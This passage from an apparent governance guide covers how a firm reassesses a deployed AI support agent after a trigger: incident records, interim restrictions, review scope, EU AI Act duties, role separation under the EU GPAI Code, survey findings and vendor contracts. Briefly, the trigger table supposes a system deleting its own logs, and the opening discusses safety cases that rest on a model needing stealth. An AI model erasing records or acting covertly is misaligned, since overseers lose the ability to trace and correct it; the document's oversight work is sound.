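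Evidence unrelated to the model's test scores can also undermine the safety case. The reviewers challenged the premise that the model would need stealth by citing the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The update passed through ordinary controls without anyone concealing it. A safety case that relies on the need for stealth should therefore lapse, or at least go back to its approver, if the model gains the power to release software on that scale.

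A short-lived case may not leave enough time for outside review. The six reviewers worked about one day a week for three months. If a case is valid only until the next round of tests, four months away in the example above, reviewers who start on the day of publication and also take three months will finish a month before it expires. A developer that wants outsiders to test its reasoning would have to involve them before release, or wait for their report before extending the case.

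## Who decides after a trigger, and how far does the reassessment go?

The engineer on duty should be able to restrict a system at once, but someone with no stake in the next launch should decide when to lift the restriction. The reassessment should cover each part of the baseline that the event puts in doubt, and anything that relies on those parts. A short test is often enough, but a change in the system's purpose, or in what it may do on its own, needs a new approval.

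### The sequence after a trigger

Suppose the managing director of the support-agent firm approved the deployment, and a risk lead who doesn't report to the head of product keeps the baseline. After a trigger, the firm would follow eight steps.

| Step | Who is responsible | A likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Record the event | Whoever notices it, with the engineer on duty | The system deletes the logs before anyone saves them |
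| Apply an interim measure | Engineer on duty | Nobody sets an end date, so it lasts for months |
| Compare with the baseline | Risk lead | The baseline describes a version that the firm has already replaced |
| Choose the scope | Risk lead | The team picks whatever fits before the next launch |
| Gather evidence | Testers who did not make the change | They repeat a test until it passes |
| Decide | Managing director, or the risk lead for small matters | Nobody decides, and the service drifts back to normal |
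| Update the baseline | Risk lead | The repair goes live but the record stays the same |
| Check the trigger | An outside reviewer or internal auditor | Staff raise the threshold because the last alarm annoyed them |

### Recording and restricting

The record should let someone who was absent reconstruct the event. The safety chapter of the EU's code for the most capable models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is a usable template, although it covers only serious incidents. Under it, a company records the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the causes, any related near misses and what it does not yet know, and keeps the file for at least five years. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds who authorised each action and who intervened.

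The Code's preamble, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, warns that companies may lose or overwrite such information before they learn of an incident. If the support-agent firm deleted its logs after 30 days and then discovered a leak that had lasted 34 days, as Asana's may have, it would have no logs from the first four days.

Interim restrictions can be easier to impose than to lift. Cuneo and colleagues let an organisation narrow or suspend an agent's activity as a protective response, but require a new decision before it expands what the agent may do. This makes sense because a needless restriction usually interrupts service for some hours, while restoring a faulty system too early may expose more people to the fault.

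The measure also has to be workable. If the refund gate fails, the firm would have to hold most refunds because its reviewers couldn't check them all. The five reviewers already handle about 6,700 cases a month and can finish 8,400 at most, while reviewing all 10,000 refund requests would add roughly 9,700 cases. The firm should find this out in a rehearsal. For some systems, such as a robot that is supporting a person, stopping is itself dangerous, so the operator has to work out the safe state for each task in advance.

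Each interim measure needs a review date. If nobody has decided by then, the restriction should stay and the question should go to a director. Otherwise a busy approver could restore the service by not answering.

### Choosing the scope

The risk lead marks each entry in the baseline as still true, no longer true or unknown. An unknown entry counts as in doubt. This requires a baseline, but CERRE points out that general-purpose AI systems generally lack an initial conformity assessment to compare with. A firm whose product is not high-risk therefore has to rely on its own record.

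A targeted test is enough if the event affects one entry and no other entry relies on it. If the firm rewords the agent's greeting, it only needs to rerun the stored conversations. If a safeguard fails, a partial review is appropriate, because other entries usually depend on that safeguard. For example, if reviewers start to miss planted errors, the firm has to re-examine the human check, the €100 limit that sends cases to it and the losses that the approver accepted, but not the separation of tenants' data. The firm needs a new approval when the purpose, the permitted users, the agent's powers or the accepted risks change, for example if the agent gains the power to cancel orders.

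*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes a similar distinction for robots. Minor changes may need only targeted regression tests, which check that existing functions still work. Changes to the robot's body, its physical authority, its exposure to hazards or its core behaviour may need a renewed evaluation of the whole system. By the same standard, raising the automatic refund limit from €100 to €1,000 needs more than a targeted test, because it makes the largest unchecked mistake ten times as expensive.

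When the scope is unclear, it usually takes less time to start narrow and widen the review if the results are bad. Suppose a targeted test takes two working days and a partial review takes ten. If one targeted test in five leads to a partial review, starting narrow takes 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 days on average instead of ten. It saves time as long as fewer than four in five tests lead to a partial review. This comparison holds only if the targeted test would reveal a wider problem. The interim measure should stay in place until the result is known.

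### When old evidence still counts

Evidence can carry over to a changed system if it covers the same versions, users and workload, and if nothing learned since has discredited it. Cuneo and colleagues allow reuse after a check of what the evidence covers and whether it is still current, but they never let authorisation carry over. If their fictional bank extended its payment assistant to trading shares, it might reuse its methods for identifying clients and tracing actions, but it would need new tests, new limits and a new authorisation.

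They also sort an organisation's capabilities into four states, which can be used to classify evidence too. Suppose the support agent's supplier retires the approved model. The replacement can also read photographs, and the firm wants to use that ability for damage claims.

| Evidence | State with the new model | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The refund tool rejects unapproved payments | Sufficient, because the tool works independently of the model | Reuse it |
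| Reviewers can handle the flagged cases | Partially sufficient, because the new model may flag more of them | Count the flagged cases in a trial |
| The agent answers the 500 stored conversations acceptably | Not yet demonstrated | Rerun the conversations |
| The agent judges photographs of damaged goods correctly | Absent | Write a test, or switch the feature off |

This follows the same logic as the *Blue Guide* rule that a provider doesn't have to repeat tests on unaffected parts of a product. The firm can switch off photographs and approve the rest, so one missing test doesn't delay the whole replacement.

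New evidence loses value if testers choose which results to report. The Spanish test described earlier allows eight errors in 300 conversations. An agent that gives unacceptable answers 5 per cent of the time has a 3.4 per cent chance of passing. If the team tests it up to five times with fresh conversations and reports only a pass, the chance of reporting one rises to 16 per cent. The file should therefore include every run, and the team should normally change the agent before retesting it.

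### Making the decision and learning from it

Cuneo and colleagues argue that deployment needs technical evidence, an accountable person who accepts the remaining risk, and permission under law, contract and policy. None of these can replace the others, so passing a test is not enough to decide the matter. The managing director might let the agent continue, add conditions, keep the restriction or withdraw the agent. The record of the decision should include the reasons for it and what would reopen it.

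The risk lead should wait until then to update the baseline. If engineers edit it first to match the live system, the comparison shows no difference and the event is hidden. The EU Code requires developers to attach a changelog to each updated Model Report, with a version number, a date and an explanation of how and why the report changed. A baseline can use the same format.

The last step is to check whether the trigger worked. The reviewer compares when the event began, when someone noticed it, when the restriction took effect and when the decision came. A long delay before anyone noticed the event suggests a bad signal, while the process is the likelier problem if the decision came long after the restriction. With an alarm at five complaints a month, a healthy agent has a 13 per cent chance of two or more false alarms in a year, so two are a weak reason to raise the threshold. Four or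 more would suggest that the firm had underestimated the normal complaint rate, because the chance of that many is only 0.3 per cent.

### Corrective action under the AI Act

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act makes some of these steps compulsory. Article 20 applies when a provider considers, or has reason to consider, that a system it has released does not conform to the Act. The provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. Seriously incomplete technical documentation could be enough to trigger this duty, even if nobody has been harmed. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes, working with any deployer that reported the risk, and inform the authorities.

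Article 26(5) gives deployers a matching duty to suspend a system that may present such a risk and to notify the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Deployers must also monitor the system in line with its instructions. After a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If they cannot reach the provider, the reporting rules of Article 73 apply to them.

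If an employer notices that its recruitment tool ranks women returning from maternity leave far below similar applicants, it has to stop using the tool and notify the vendor and the authority. The vendor then has to investigate and correct the fault. Neither article specifies what evidence the employer needs before it starts using the tool again. The vendor relies on its own tests to say the tool is fixed, and the people in its test data may not resemble this employer's applicants. Before using the repaired version, the employer can run past applications through it and check how it ranks women returning from maternity leave.

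### Who should hold the authority?

The EU Code has the most detailed model for dividing responsibility inside a company. It binds only the developers that sign it, but a smaller firm can copy the structure. Measure 8.1 separates four responsibilities and describes a way to assign them that the Code presumes to be adequate.

| Responsibility | Holder under the Code | Holder at the support-agent firm |
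|---|---|---|
| Oversight of the whole process | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body | One non-executive director |
| Ownership of the risk, including the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products | Head of product |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer | Risk lead |
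| Assurance that the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside assurance as appropriate | An outside reviewer, once a year |

The separation between ownership and monitoring matters most after a trigger, when the head of product manages the response and someone who is not responsible for selling a product assesses the risk. Measure 8.1 does not specify who decides if they disagree about restarting the system.

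The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets these provisions without changing the Code. It considers their wording, context and purpose, and compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification, and includes a detailed checklist.

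Each possible decision-maker has a weakness. The product owner knows the system and can act quickly, but may have promised customers a launch date. A risk officer has no launch to protect, but may be too cautious, because colleagues will blame the officer for an accident and rarely for lost sales. A board has authority over both, but if it meets every three months, the average wait for its next meeting is six weeks. An outside assessor is more independent than any of them, but needs time to learn the system and does not bear the consequences of the decision.

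The support-agent firm would probably do best to split the work. The head of product proposes a response, the risk lead chooses the scope and can keep a restriction in place, and the managing director decides. If the risk lead objects, the non-executive director hears both sides within two working days. The outside reviewer checks a sample of past decisions, including those where staff dismissed an event as minor.

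This works only if the risk lead has the means to disagree. Measure 8.2 requires companies to give enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible. A risk lead who must ask the product team for logs, or wait for its engineers to run a test, is not really independent of that team.

### What organisations report doing

Large companies seem to have assigned responsibility for AI more often than they have agreed on who is responsible when it causes harm. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) found that 98 per cent of surveyed executives had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. When asked who is responsible for harm caused by AI agents, only 17 per cent chose the chief information or technology officer, which was the most common answer.

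Eighty per cent of respondents said that an AI incident had reached their board or senior executives in the past year. Of those organisations, 40 per cent changed an AI policy or framework in response, or just under a third of the whole sample. These figures do not measure reassessment directly, because a company could review one system thoroughly and leave its policy alone, or rewrite the policy without looking at the system again.

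The survey also relies on executives' own reports and is not an independent audit, as Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*. In September, the polling company Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The survey therefore does not cover small firms or the United States. IBM also sells AI governance software, so it benefits if companies think their governance is weak. No independent audit of how often organisations reassess deployed systems appears to have been published.

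When AI is deployed faster than governance develops, 56 per cent of the executives said they continue within agreed risk limits, and 33 per cent said they delay. Continuing can be sensible if someone measures whether the system stays within the limits and can stop it if it does not. That may be difficult in practice. IBM (2026) reported in June that two-thirds of surveyed chief information and technology officers were held accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

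### What a deployer needs from its vendor

Much of that missing control lies with suppliers. In IBM's autumn survey, 54 per cent of executives acknowledged gaps in how their governance covers the AI of vendors and partners, 21 per cent monitored third-party AI risk continuously, and 13 per cent required independent assurance or certification. A deployer can close part of the gap by contract:

- **Notice of changes.** The vendor announces changes to the model, system prompt, filters, tools and routing before they take effect. It may make urgent security repairs first, but must report them within a day.
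- **Version pinning.** The deployer can stay on one named snapshot until a stated retirement date.
- **Logs.** The vendor records which version answered each request and which filters ran, and keeps the records long enough for an investigation.
- **Time to test.** Both versions remain available during the notice period, and the deployer may test them and show the results to auditors and regulators.

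The deployer can use the time its own tests take to work out how much notice it needs. The support-agent firm runs its 500 conversations twice on the old version and once on the new one, which produces 1,500 replies. If a person needs two minutes to mark each reply, marking takes 50 hours, or a little over three working days for two people. A repair and another run of the new version would take several more days. Thirty days' notice would leave ample time for this work, but 24 hours would be too short even to mark the first set of replies.

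A pinned version keeps its faults, so its retirement date matters, and a deployer should start its tests well before then. If a large supplier won't negotiate with a small firm, the firm can choose a supplier that already documents pinned versions, run its own checks for silent updates, and keep a second supplier's model tested and ready. Compensation clauses are a poor substitute, since the deployer gets money after the damage but no notice that anything has changed.

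### The support agent's trigger register

The firm can put its triggers and responses into one table. The numbers and deadlines below are illustrative. The limits for reviewers and complaints come from the queue and alarm calculations in earlier sections, and another firm would have to recalculate them from its own staffing, traffic and tolerance for harm.

| Event | Signal | Threshold | Interim measure | Decision-maker | Deadline | Scope |
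|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model change | Supplier's notice, or an hourly check for silent updates | Any new snapshot or unexplained shift | Stay on the approved snapshot; if that is impossible, hold refunds | Risk lead | Before release; 5 working days for a silent update | Targeted test; partial review if more than 20 of 500 marks change |
| New country or customer group | Sales proposal, or users' locations and languages | Any proposal, or 1% of a month's conversations | Delay the launch; pass these users to staff | Managing director; risk lead for launches inside an approved envelope | Before launch; 10 working days if the users are already there | Partial review; new approval for children or other excluded groups |
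| Overloaded reviewers | Weekly utilisation; planted errors caught | 88% or more; 15 or fewer of 20 | Hold refunds over €100 until the next day | Risk lead | 5 working days | Partial review of the human check and refund limit |
| Bypassed approval | Refund and release logs | One case | Hold refunds, or return to the last approved version | Managing director | Restrict at once; decide in 2 working days | Partial review of the gate and every case it should have stopped |
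| Cross-tenant access | Mismatched tenant identifiers, or a shopper's report | One record | Cut access to order records for all tenants | Managing director, with a data-protection adviser | Restrict at once; tell affected tenants the same day; decide before access returns | Partial review of all six components; new approval if the design must change |
| Harmful output | Confirmed complaints; a random sample of conversations | Five complaints in a month, or one severe output | Block the topic if the output is severe | Risk lead; managing director if severe | 5 working days; 1 if severe | Targeted test; partial review if nobody foresaw the harm |

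One event can meet several thresholds. If a new model flags a third more cases, the reviewers' load rises from 40 to 53 cases an hour, above the 50 they can finish. The firm should run a single partial review, using the strictest interim measure and the earliest deadline that those thresholds require. If it ran two separate reviews, one could approve the model because its answers are good, and the other could approve the human oversight because the reviewers have not changed.
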